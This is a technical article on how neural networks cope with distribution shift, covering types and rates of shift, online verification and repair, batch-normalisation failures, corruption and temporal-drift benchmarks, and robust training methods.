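# Neural networks under changing inputs: robustness, online training and online repair

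## What does it mean for a deployed network's inputs to change?

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into an output, such as a score for each kind of object the image might show. It consists of layers, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, adds constants, and applies a simple non-linear function to the result. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) uses the example of SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 18 layers and 727,626 adjustable weights and constants.

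To train a network, engineers collect example inputs with labels, which are the correct answers. They run the network on these examples, measure the error, and shift every weight a little in the direction that reduces it. They repeat these steps many times, then test the network on examples they held back. Once deployed, the trained network, called the source model, receives an input stream, a sequence of inputs that usually have no labels. Its weights ordinarily stay fixed from then on.

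A network's test score predicts its performance in use only if the data keep coming from the same distribution. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) explains that conventional machine learning assumes this, treating every example in training, testing and deployment as an independent draw from one fixed distribution $P(x,y)$ over inputs $x$ and labels $y$. Distribution shift occurs when the data at time $t$ come from a distribution $P_t(x,y)$ that differs from the training distribution $P_{\text{train}}(x,y)$.

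The inputs to a car's image classifier, trained on daylight images, can change gradually or suddenly. As the light fades in the late afternoon, each camera frame is almost identical to the one before, but when the car enters a tunnel, the picture changes within about a second. *Learned Camera Gain and Exposure Control for Improved Visual Feature Detection* (2021) puts the change in brightness at such a transition at up to 120 dB, which is a factor of a million by the usual convention for image sensors. *Zeus* (2020), the aUToronto team's account of its competition car, describes a real case. Before the car entered a ten-metre tunnel, its detector correctly reported the traffic lights ahead as green. Inside, the camera adjusted its exposure to the dark, the view beyond the exit washed out, and the detector reported the lights as red, though neither the lights nor the network's weights had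 changed. The car slowed down unnecessarily.

### What changes

The joint distribution $P(x,y)$ factors as $P(x)\,P(y\mid x)$ or as $P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$. In the standard types of shift, one factor changes while the other stays fixed.

- Covariate shift: $P(x)$ changes and $P(y\mid x)$ does not. The inputs look different, but the correct answer for any given input is what it always was. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. The textbook case in *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) is a classifier that learned cats and dogs from photographs and then has to sort cartoons.
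- Label shift: $P(y)$ changes and $P(x\mid y)$ does not. Each class looks the same as before but turns up more or less often, as flu does in cold weather, in the example from *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023).
- Concept shift: $P(y\mid x)$ changes and $P(x)$ does not. The same input now has a different correct answer. Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, imagine road-surface features that meant "safe" on a dry road and mean "unsafe" on a wet one.

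Label shift, a change in how often each class appears, can sharply lower a measured score even when the network recognizes each class as well as before. Suppose a cyclist detector flags 90% of the frames that contain a cyclist and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If one frame in ten contains a cyclist, about 91% of the frames it flags are correct. If only one frame in a hundred does after dark, the figure drops to about 48%, although the detector's error rates are unchanged. Prati and de Faria (2026) warn in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* that this effect can trigger drift alarms and needless updates when only the mix of classes has changed.

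The vocabulary varies between fields. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) follows data-stream research in using "concept drift" for any change in $P(x,y)$, with a change in $P(x)$ called "virtual" drift and a change in $P(y\mid x)$ called "real" drift. Hodge and colleagues count the arrival of a new class as label shift, whereas Maharana and colleagues treat it as a separate case, semantic shift, and leave it out of their survey. The three narrow definitions are more useful for choosing a remedy because they separate the changes that can be detected from unlabelled inputs from those that can't.

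Real streams rarely fit only one of these categories, though. Fading daylight is close to pure covariate shift, because a dim pedestrian is still a pedestrian, but it probably brings some label shift too, since the mix of road users changes in the evening. The tunnel is a harder case because once over-exposure has turned a green lamp into a white patch, the image may no longer contain enough information to determine the right answer. The answer most often right for such patches in the training data may be wrong here. Maharana and colleagues note that most methods for adapting a network without labels assume covariate shift. That assumption is weakest in the frames where the image has degraded most.

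### How fast it changes

Cerqueira and colleagues describe a change by the position $d_s$ in the stream where it starts and the position $d_e$ where it is complete. Its width is $w=d_e-d_s$. A change is abrupt if $w=0$, meaning that one input comes from the old distribution and the next from the new, and gradual if $w>0$.

Specialists divide the second case further. They use "gradual" only when old and new conditions alternate and the new one takes up a growing share of the inputs, as when a car drives past longer and longer stretches of shade. They use "incremental" when the condition itself moves through intermediate stages, as when the sky slowly darkens. Both are gradual in the broad sense of a shift spread over many inputs in small steps.

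Change can also recur. *The Window Dilemma* cites public transport, where weekday and weekend patterns alternate. The car leaves the tunnel after a minute, and daylight returns the next morning. Other shifts take much longer. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) lists seasons, ageing sensors and fashion, since pedestrians' clothes change over the life of a vehicle.

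Many small changes to an input can add up to a large one. In *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021), Tianhao Wei and Changliu Liu of Carnegie Mellon University ran a classifier on an image whose every pixel darkened by 1/256 of the full range at each time step. Nobody would notice one step, but after 128 of them, a pixel that began at half brightness is black. When change is gradual, the size of the next step is bounded, so what is known about the current input can be used to infer something about the next. An abrupt change removes that bound.

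### Specifications, proofs and counterexamples

Test accuracy is an average. For a safety-critical system engineers often want something stronger, a requirement on every input in some set. Such a requirement is a specification. Wei and Liu write it as

$$f(\mathcal{X})\subseteq\mathcal{Y},$$

where $f$ is the network, $\mathcal{X}$ a set of inputs and $\mathcal{Y}$ the set of acceptable outputs. In the car, $\mathcal{X}$ might contain every image that differs from the current frame by at most 2/256 at each pixel, and $\mathcal{Y}$ every output in which "pedestrian" has the highest score. There are far too many such images to test one at a time.

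Verification tries to determine mathematically whether a network maps every input in $\mathcal{X}$ into $\mathcal{Y}$. A verifier returns a proof, a counterexample (an input in $\mathcal{X}$ whose output falls outside $\mathcal{Y}$), or neither if it runs out of time. The annual verification competition, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, gives 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, nothing for a timeout, and minus 150 for a wrong answer. When tools disagree, the organisers accept a claimed violation only if its counterexample is valid, which they can check by running the network once.

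The value of a proof depends on the choice of $\mathcal{Y}$, which is difficult in deployment because nobody has labelled the current frame. The verifier can take the network's own answer for that frame and prove that no nearby image changes it, but this shows only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. A detector that reads an over-exposed green light as red, and does the same for every similar image, would pass. Some specifications don't need a label for each input because they come from physics or operating rules. Wei and Liu required a network that predicts human motion to keep its predicted speeds and accelerations within fixed limits. Sotoudeh and Thakur mention an aircraft collision-avoidance network that must never steer towards a nearby attacker.

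A specification built around the current input also goes out of date. In the dimming-image example, the tolerance is 2/256 and the image darkens by 1/256 per step. The first proof remains valid for the set of images it covered, but by the third step the new frame lies outside that set.

One could try to prove everything before deployment. Wei and Liu write the offline requirement as

$$f^{t'}\Big(\bigcup_t \mathcal{X}(t)\Big)\subseteq\bigcap_t \mathcal{Y}(t)\quad\text{for all } t',$$

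which means that every version of the network must map every input that could ever arrive to an output acceptable at every moment. They call this conservative and often intractable. For a classifier it can be plainly impossible: if one frame requires "pedestrian" and a later one "truck", no output satisfies both. Online verification checks the smaller claim $f^t(\mathcal{X}(t))\subseteq\mathcal{Y}(t)$ afresh at each step, before any other part of the system uses the output. The superscript on $f$ is there because the weights may change during use as well.

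### Repair and forgetting

A counterexample shows that the network is faulty, but not what to do about it. Repair means changing the trained network to remove the known fault while changing as little else as possible. Sotoudeh and Thakur list four requirements: the repaired network should be correct on the inputs the original got wrong and on similar inputs, unchanged on dissimilar ones, and quick to compute.

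*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) states the problem formally. Given the original weights $\theta^0$, an input set $A$, an output set $B$ and a budget $k$, decide whether some $\theta$ that differs from $\theta^0$ in at most $k$ places satisfies $N_\theta(x)\in B$ for all $x\in A$. The budget is meant to ensure that "the rest of the safety case survives", where a safety case is the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe. But a small change in the weights is only a proxy for a small change in behaviour. Changing one weight in an early layer can affect the output for many inputs, so someone still has to check that the rest of the behaviour has been preserved.

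The obvious alternative is to retrain the network with the inputs it got wrong added to the training data. Sotoudeh and Thakur object that this takes days or weeks even for SqueezeNet, that the original data may be private or lost, and that the new network may have new faults. Fine-tuning, which continues training on a small set of new examples, takes less computation but risks catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new data. If the car's classifier trains on dusk images all evening, it may do badly the next morning. Forgetting does more harm when changes recur, because the network meets the forgotten conditions again. Maharana and colleagues add that a network adapting without labels can lose the general competence that its developers validated before release, as well as its skill on an earlier task.

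### Four responses

Engineers can train the network in advance for a wide range of conditions and keep its weights fixed after deployment. They can detect when the inputs have become unsuitable, then stop the network or hand control to a simpler system. They can also update the weights online from the inputs that arrive, or repair a specific fault online once a verifier or an accident has exposed it. These responses use different information, but engineers can combine them. For example, a repair needs a detector to trigger it.

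| Response | Weights change in use? | Labels | Formal specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train in advance | No | During training | Only if the training aims at a provable guarantee |
| Detect and stop | No | Not for a change in $P(x)$; usually for a change in $P(y\mid x)$ | Only if the detector is a verifier |
| Update online | Yes | Either true labels or the network's own predictions in their place | Only if the updated network must carry a proof |
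| Repair online | Yes | Correct outputs for the faulty inputs, unless a general rule supplies them | Yes, even if only for a finite list of inputs |

Labels are scarcer than inputs. Prati and de Faria point to payment fraud, where confirmation arrives weeks after the prediction, and to lending, where the lender learns the outcome only for applicants the model accepted. Nobody will label the car's tunnel frames while it is in the tunnel. Test-time adaptation is attractive because it updates a network from unlabelled inputs, but the danger is that the network then trains on its own mistakes.

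"Online" can refer to very different deadlines, and a method that is practical under one can be useless under another. The strictest deadline is the time between two inputs, which is 33 milliseconds for a camera at 30 frames per second. A looser one allows seconds or minutes, and most formal methods fall in this range. Wei and Liu's fastest check of the dimming image averaged about 37 seconds per step, during which a car at 50 km/h travels half a kilometre. Kaulen and colleagues describe competition time limits of 3.6 minutes to an hour per check as typical examples. The loosest deadline is the time between releases, when engineers collect faults from vehicles in service, retrain or repair the network overnight or over weeks, and ship a new version.

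### The two open problems

Wei and Liu made verification faster for streams that change step by step. They left for future work how to train networks that are robust to online change and how to repair networks online using the results of online verification.

Their image experiment shows why the first matters. They found it hard to train a classifier that could withstand such a large change in brightness, and the verifier easily found violations. Two of their three methods for speeding up checks under changing inputs start from a region already proved safe, so they could not demonstrate those methods on this task. If a network is fragile, faster verification mostly finds violations sooner. "Online change" in their paper also covers changing weights as well as changing inputs. The goal can therefore be either a fixed network that keeps meeting its requirements as the light fades, or a network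 that can go on learning without losing the properties already proved of it.

The second problem is how to repair the network once Wei and Liu's algorithm finds a violation. At that point the algorithm returns "Need repair", and the system has to halt. A full solution would use the counterexample at time $t$ to find new weights $W'$ for which $f_{W'}(\mathcal{X}(t))\subseteq\mathcal{Y}(t)$ holds, keep the requirements that the old weights already met, and finish while the result is still useful. Wei and Liu set no deadline for the repair and no measure of how much other behaviour it may disturb. A ten-minute repair might be fast enough for a vehicle that can pull over and wait, but the car in the tunnel would be back in daylight long before the repair finished.

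## Why do networks fail when their inputs change, and how much do they lose?

A network with fixed weights computes the same function after its inputs shift, but a function that separates two classes well in one region of input space can separate them badly in another. How much accuracy the network loses depends on where the shifted classes lie relative to its decision boundary, the surface where its predicted class changes.

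### A two-class example

Suppose each input is a single number. Class A clusters around −1 and class B around +1, both with a normal distribution of standard deviation 0.5, and the two classes are equally common. The best possible classifier answers "B" whenever the input exceeds a threshold of 0. Now add the same amount $d$ to every input and leave the threshold where it was. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution function, the mean error is

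$$e(d)=\tfrac12\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{d-1}{0.5}\right)+\Phi\!\left(\frac{-d-1}{0.5}\right)\right].$$

| Shift $d$ | Errors on class A | Errors on class B | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 15.9% | 0.1% | 8.0% |
| 1 | 50.0% | below 0.01% | 25.0% |

At $d=1$ the classifier gets half of class A wrong and almost none of class B, a difference the mean doesn't show. This matters a good deal if, for example, class A is pedestrians.

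In the formula, the error depends on the total displacement, not the path, so ten steps of 0.1 end at the same 25% error as one jump of 1. But the first step adds only 0.2 percentage points and the tenth adds 4.0, because by then the bulk of class A is crossing the threshold. An operator who sees no harm in the first few steps has therefore learned little about the next few. Gradual change is easier to handle only if a person or an algorithm uses the extra time to react.

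Moving the threshold to 1 reverses this damage and brings the error back to 2.3%, because the classes are as far apart as before. If instead the centres stay put and the standard deviation doubles to 1, as might happen when a camera amplifies both signal and noise in the dark, the error is 15.9%, and no other threshold does better. Real shifts cause a mix of recoverable and unrecoverable losses, and a drop in accuracy doesn't show how much of each there is.

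### Features that stop predicting the label

Training strengthens any feature that helps predict the label in the training data. The training error does not distinguish features of the object itself from features that only appear alongside it in that dataset.

One example is Yearbook, a collection of 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors taken between 1905 and 2013, where the task is to predict each student's recorded sex. Hairstyles and clothing are useful clues within a decade, but they change between decades. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, trained 12 image classifiers of different designs and sizes on these portraits. They also trained a linear classifier on top of each of nine large pretrained encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of features), keeping the encoders' weights frozen. They made similar comparisons on product reviews and on abstracts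 of scientific papers. Each model's results form a matrix whose entry $M_{ij}$ is the performance on period $j$ of a model trained on everything up to period $i$, so the entries with $j>i$ measure performance on data from after the training period.

Models that relied on local, highly discriminative details were the most accurate within the training period, but their accuracy fell fastest afterwards. The frozen encoders started lower and declined more gradually. If this holds generally, choosing a network by its test score tends to favour the features most likely to go out of date. I would give the encoders' slower decline somewhat less weight, because several were trained on web images collected well after 2013.

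Texture can be unreliable in the same way. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites Geirhos and colleagues' finding that a bias towards texture makes vision models especially sensitive to blur, which removes fine detail. It also cites Bao and colleagues, who studied CLIP, a family of encoders trained on images paired with text. They found that as corruption gets worse, CLIP's internal representations of different classes move closer together and the spread within each class shrinks. In the two-class example, both the distance between the centres and the standard deviation would fall, and the error would rise if the distance fell faster.

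### Normalisation statistics that no longer fit

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which keep the numbers passing between other layers in a standard range. Such a layer takes a value $h$ and computes

$$\hat h=\gamma\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta,$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance over the current batch of images. In use, the layer normally applies averages stored from training.

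Suppose the values at one point in the network had mean 10 and standard deviation 2 in training, and the mean drops to 6 in dim light. The layer still subtracts 10 and divides by 2, so its output has mean −2 instead of 0. If $\gamma=1$, $\beta=0$ and a ReLU follows, only about 2% of the values stay above zero, down from half, so the later layers receive almost nothing from that part of the network.

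One can test this explanation by changing only the statistics. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) recomputed $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ from each batch of test images in ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier, and kept all the learned weights fixed. Accuracy on heavily corrupted photographs rose from 18.0% to 31.5%. ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of clean photographs correctly, so recomputing the statistics recovered roughly a quarter of the lost accuracy.

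Something else must account for the rest of the lost accuracy, and networks without batch normalisation fail too. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) tested several such networks on the same heavy corruptions in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*. ViT-B16, a transformer that processes an image as a grid of patches, reached 39.8% accuracy, and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-tiny reached 29.1%. Both beat ResNet-50 but still misclassified most of the images.

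### Boundaries that the training data leave open

Training data constrain a decision boundary only in the directions in which the data vary. Give the two-class inputs a second coordinate $x_2$, say the density of fog, which is 0 in every training photograph. Consider the classifiers that answer "B" when

$$x_1+k\,x_2>0.$$

Every value of $k$ gives the same errors on the training data, so plain gradient descent leaves $k$ at its random starting value.

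When fog changes $x_2$ to 1, a classifier with $k=0$ is unaffected, but one with $k=1$ has a mean error of 25%, the same as if every input had moved by 1. Testing on held-out data from the training distribution would not have revealed this difference, however much data was used. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so there are many directions in which the training photographs barely vary.

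### High confidence on unfamiliar inputs

A classifier usually converts its scores into probabilities, and engineers treat the highest one as its confidence. In the two-class example the correct probability of class B, before any shift, is

$$p(B\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-8x}}.$$

This probability rises towards 1 as $x$ moves away from the boundary, because the formula assumes that $x$ came from one of the two clusters. An input of 5 lies eight standard deviations from the nearest centre and resembles nothing in the training data, but the formula gives class B a probability within $10^{-17}$ of 1.

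Confidence is therefore a poor warning that accuracy has dropped. After a shift of 1, accuracy in the example falls from 98% to 75%, while average confidence falls only from 98% to 94%. A car that handed over control only when its classifier's confidence was low would do so far too rarely.

Conversely, accuracy can hold up while the probabilities become less trustworthy. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, under 19 types of corruption at five severities. Mild corruption sometimes raised the share of correct answers while making the probabilities over the answer options less trustworthy. Some answers stayed the same but with much lower probability, and others changed from wrong to right but were unstable. The benchmark deliberately selects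 images whose predictions react to corruption, so it shows that the effect exists but doesn't measure how common it is.

### A general bound and its limits

The calculation for two classes requires knowing how the inputs moved. Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved a more general inequality in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010). For any classifier $h$ in a family $\mathcal H$, with training distribution $S$ and new distribution $T$,

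$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le \varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(S,T)+\lambda,\qquad \lambda=\min_{h'\in\mathcal H}\big[\varepsilon_S(h')+\varepsilon_T(h')\big].$$

A classifier's error on the new data $T$, $\varepsilon_T(h)$, is at most its error on the old data $S$ plus two further terms. The first depends on the divergence $d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$, which is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in the family, between how often the pair disagrees on $S$ and how often it disagrees on $T$. One can estimate this divergence from unlabelled inputs. The second term, $\lambda$, is the lowest combined error on $S$ and $T$ that any single classifier in the family can achieve.

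For the two-class example with a shift of 1, and with $\mathcal H$ containing every possible threshold, the three terms are 2.3%, 34.2% and 16.0%. They add up to a bound of 52.5%. The true error is 25%, so the bound holds, but it is higher than the 50% error expected from tossing a coin.

A high bound doesn't predict a large loss, and the loss can still be large when the divergence is low. The bound also includes $\lambda$, which depends on labels from the new distribution that a deployed system seldom has. Under pure concept shift, the divergence is zero because the inputs are distributed as before, yet every answer could be wrong.

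The bound also doesn't measure how much accuracy an update could recover. In the example, $\lambda$ is 16% because one threshold has to be used for both distributions, and the best compromise is 0.5. A network that updates online can move its threshold to 1 and bring its error back to 2.3%. If the old conditions return, the moved threshold is wrong for them, so the compromise matters again.

### ImageNet-C and CCC

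Researchers measure how much accuracy real networks lose by damaging test images in controlled ways. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C from the validation photographs of ImageNet, a standard dataset with 1,000 object classes. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, including sensor noise, motion blur, frost, fog and JPEG compression, at five severities each, which gives 75 damaged versions of each photograph. Networks are not supposed to be trained on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to test them on corruptions absent from their training data.

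Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network that serves as the yardstick. For corruption $c$ and severity $s$, with $E$ for the error rate,

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}}.$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over all 15 corruptions, expressed as a percentage. ResNet-50 scores 76.7, so it makes roughly three-quarters as many errors as AlexNet. Its scores on individual corruptions range from 57 for brightness changes to 89 for frosted-glass blur. ResNet-50 is also much better than AlexNet on clean photographs, with an error rate of 23.9% against 43.5%. When Hendrycks and Dietterich counted only the extra errors that corruption causes, they found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet-50.

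Many later papers instead report plain accuracy at the highest severity. Sójka and colleagues report 18.0% for their unadapted ResNet-50 on this measure. The same network can have an mCE of 76.7 and an accuracy of 18.0%, and the two figures are easy to confuse.

ImageNet-C consists of separate conditions, but a deployed network receives a continuous stream of images. Researchers used to simulate a stream by joining the most severe copy of each of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions end to end, so every change was abrupt. Press and colleagues designed the continually changing corruptions benchmark, CCC, to change gradually. Every image receives two corruptions, and one fades as the other grows, in severity steps of 0.25. Each step lasts for 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images, and a full run has 7.5 million images.

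They also wanted to keep the difficulty constant, so that any fall in an adapting network's accuracy would be caused by the network and not by harder images. They measured the accuracy of an unadapted ResNet-50 on 5,000 photographs for each combination of corruptions, a total of more than 463 million damaged images. They then chose sequences that keep its accuracy near 34% (easy), 17% (medium) or 2% (hard). On the finished benchmark, the ResNet-50 scored 34.1%, 17.3% and 1.5%.

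ResNet-50's score on CCC is thus a setting of the benchmark and doesn't measure how much accuracy networks lose to gradual change. Sójka and colleagues report 16.8% for their source model on the medium version with the fastest transitions, which is close to the target. Scores for other networks are informative. Press and colleagues ran nine pretrained networks on the medium version without adaptation, and their scores ranged from 12.2% to 47.8%, with ViT-B16 at 42.0%.

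Both benchmarks report averages, so a good score under darkening wouldn't rule out violations like those Wei and Liu's verifier found in the dimming image.

### Drift over years

Artificial corruptions are convenient, but nobody knows how well they represent the changes that happen over time. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) provides six prediction tasks from five datasets of timestamped examples. Networks train on data from earlier years and are tested on data from later ones. The results for ordinary training are below, without standard deviations.

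| Task | Training period | Later period | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex from yearbook portraits | 98.0% | 79.5% | 18.5 |
| Land use from satellite images | 58.1% | 54.1% | 4.0 |
| Hospital readmission | 73.0% | 61.3% | 11.7 |
| Death in hospital (AUC) | 90.9% | 72.9% | 18.0 |
| Topic of news headlines | 79.4% | 70.4% | 9.0 |
| Field of scientific papers | 53.8% | 45.9% | 7.8 |

AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above one who survived, so 50% is chance. The other scores are accuracies on examples held out from training.

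The abstract of *Wild-Time* gives an average drop of 20%, but these six drops average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the original score. Yao and colleagues also included only datasets on which performance fell substantially, so their figures show that ageing can do this much harm but don't estimate what a typical network loses.

Elapsed time is a crude measure of shift. On the yearbook portraits, networks trained on pictures from before 1970 did better on the early 1990s than on the early 1980s, perhaps because some older fashions had come back. A lower score may also mean that the later data are harder for any model. To check, Yao and colleagues trained networks on both periods and concluded that the shift caused the lower scores. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) is more cautious, citing classes that overlap more as time passes. It argues that the gap in such benchmarks often reflects a delay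 in adapting rather than a complete failure to generalise.

Language models also perform worse as text changes over time. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports steady changes in the topics, sentence structure and document length of three large collections of web text used for pretraining. A model's performance declines smoothly as the time between its training text and its test text increases. The decline is steeper when the test text is newer than the training text than when it is older. A likely reason is that text can refer to earlier events but not later ones.

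### Large pretrained models

Pretraining on far more images reduces the loss without removing it. *DINOv3* (2025) describes an encoder with 7 billion parameters that learned from images without labels. With a linear classifier on top it reaches 88.4% accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs and an error score of 19.6 on ImageNet-C, where lower is better. Its predecessor DINOv2 scores 24.1. SigLIP 2, an encoder trained on images with text, is slightly better on clean photographs, at 89.1%, and clearly worse on corrupted ones, with an error score of 30.0. (These error scores aren't comparable with ResNet-50's 18.0%, which is an accuracy at the highest severity only.)

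Vision-language models also withstand many common corruptions. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) suggests this is because their enormous training sets already contain such images. If so, ImageNet-C has become a weaker test of unfamiliar inputs, because snow and JPEG artefacts are not new to a model trained on a large part of the web.

The remaining weaknesses are less obvious. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested nine open-weight vision-language models on 49 kinds of image alteration, in 133 settings. On 869 questions from MMBench, a multiple-choice test about the content of images, the models answered 85% to 91% correctly with unaltered pictures. Severe darkening lowered accuracy by an average of 1.6 percentage points, while mild frosted-glass blur, which looks far less serious to a person, lowered it by 8.1. Turning the picture upside down lowered accuracy more than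 39 of the 42 alterations with graded severity did at their highest level.

Each model lost between 26 and 34 points in its worst setting, and the largest drops came from resampling and elastic distortion. Resampling is an ordinary step in preparing images for a network, so a software update that changes how a camera's pictures are resized could cause a large shift even if the scene, lens and model stay the same.

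These drops are worse than they look, because the models can answer many questions without seeing the picture. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, from Alibaba, scores 90.2% with clean pictures, 42.0% with no picture, and 60.0% under its worst alteration, which therefore removes 63% of the benefit of having a picture. The larger 30-billion-parameter version is no better protected than the 4-billion one, since its worst drop is slightly larger (29.4 points against 26.3). However, most alterations do little harm at low severity, where between 64% and 90% of them, depending on the model, lower the score by at most one point.

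### Failures outside the laboratory

Failures in real use are harder to interpret because there is rarely a controlled comparison. Yao and colleagues describe Google Flu Trends, which estimated the incidence of flu from internet searches. It did remarkably well in 2008 but predicted double the true incidence in 2013. This shows that a deployed predictor can go badly wrong as its inputs change, but the system was a simple regression, not a neural network, so its failure isn't evidence about normalisation layers or learned image features. We also can't identify the cause from the overestimate alone. People may have searched for flu more often without being ill, or the search engine may have changed what it prompted them to type.

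When the aUToronto car misclassified green lights as red in a tunnel, the team could trace the error to the camera's exposure, which makes this case better evidence about cause. But it was a single incident on a competition prototype, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen in production vehicles.

Losses are larger on hospital records. The mortality model in *Wild-Time* was trained on admissions from 2008 to 2013 and lost 18 points of AUC on later patients, though it was not used in their care. Its inputs are the codes that hospitals assign to diagnoses and treatments. American hospitals switched from the ICD-9 coding system to ICD-10 in October 2015, in the middle of the later period. Some of the drop may therefore come from the new codes rather than from changes in the patients or their care.

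## Can a network be trained in advance to withstand change?

Wei and Liu proposed training "online-change robust networks" but did not define the term. It could mean that the output stays the same under a specified kind of change, that the average loss stays low on every distribution close to the training distribution, or that the loss stays low on a slowly changing input stream, however long it runs. A network with fixed weights can't meet the last requirement without further assumptions.

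### Possible definitions

Invariance requires the same output at every setting of a named transformation. If $T_u$ is the transformation (say, darkening an image by an amount $u$) and $U$ is the range of settings, then

$$f(T_u(x))=f(x)\quad\text{for all }x\in\mathcal X,\ u\in U.$$

Data augmentation, adversarial training and certified training all aim at this.

Distributional robustness puts a ceiling $c$ on the average loss $\ell$ over every distribution $Q$ within a distance $\epsilon$ of the training distribution $P$:

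$$\sup_{Q:\,D(P,Q)\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]\le c.$$

Distributionally robust optimisation aims at this.

Robustness to a rate of change applies to a whole stream of distributions $P_0,P_1,\dots$ in which no step is larger than $\Delta$. With $f_t$ for the network in use at time $t$, it requires

$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim P_t}\big[\ell(f_t(x),y)\big]\le c\quad\text{for all }t,\ \text{whenever every } D(P_s,P_{s+1})\le\Delta.$$

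Small steps add up, so after $t$ steps the inputs can be as far as $t\Delta$ from where they started. If the weights never change, a guarantee up to distance $\epsilon$ therefore lasts $\epsilon/\Delta$ steps. Slower drift makes it last longer, but not indefinitely.

A learner that keeps receiving labelled examples can do better. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) cites a classical bound of order $(\nu\Delta)^{1/3}$ on such a learner's expected error, where $\nu$, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the family of classifiers is. Making the drift a thousand times slower reduces this bound only tenfold. The cube root comes from balancing two errors when choosing how many recent examples to learn from. With $m$ examples, the sampling error is about $\sqrt{\nu/m}$ and the error from out-of-date examples is about $m\Delta$. The two are equal at $m=(\nu/\Delta^2)^{1/3}$.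 For a single threshold ($\nu=1$) and a drift of $\Delta=0.001$, this gives roughly 100 examples and an error around 0.1, ignoring constants.

This calculation requires knowing $\Delta$ in advance. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) removes that requirement by choosing the sample size from the data, and *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (2015) allows the drift rate to vary arbitrarily. Both methods still need a supply of labels, so they don't help a network whose weights stay fixed after deployment.

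Wei and Liu measure the rate by the movement of the input set:

$$\Delta_{in}^*=\max_t\ \max_{x'\in\mathcal X(t+1)}\ \min_{x\in\mathcal X(t)}\lVert x'-x\rVert .$$

For their dimming image this is 1/256, measured as the largest change at any pixel. The natural reading of their open problem combines a limit on $\Delta_{in}^*$ with the requirement that $f(\mathcal X(t))\subseteq\mathcal Y(t)$ at every step. That is stricter than a limit on average loss, and none of the training methods below targets it directly.

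### Training on transformed inputs

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the examples as they are. Researchers call this empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. Data augmentation applies a random transformation to each example first:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb E_{u}\big[\ell(f_\theta(T_u(x)),y)\big].$$

This can fix a fault without a loss of accuracy. In the earlier fog example, clear photographs left the classifier's weight $k$ on fog density undetermined. Adding random fog to photographs of both classes makes every value except $k=0$ increase the training loss, without reducing accuracy in clear weather.

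Training on changed inputs can increase error on unchanged ones when the change moves inputs along the same feature that separates the classes. If half the training data in the earlier two-class example have a shift of 0 and half a shift of 1, training settles on a compromise threshold of 0.5. Error on shifted inputs falls from 25% to 8.0%, but error on unshifted inputs rises from 2.3% to 8.0%. A network that could estimate the shift from elsewhere in the image, such as its overall brightness, could adjust its threshold to match and avoid most of this increase.

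Adversarial training replaces the average over $u$ with a maximum:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{u\in U}\ell(f_\theta(T_u(x)),y)\Big].$$

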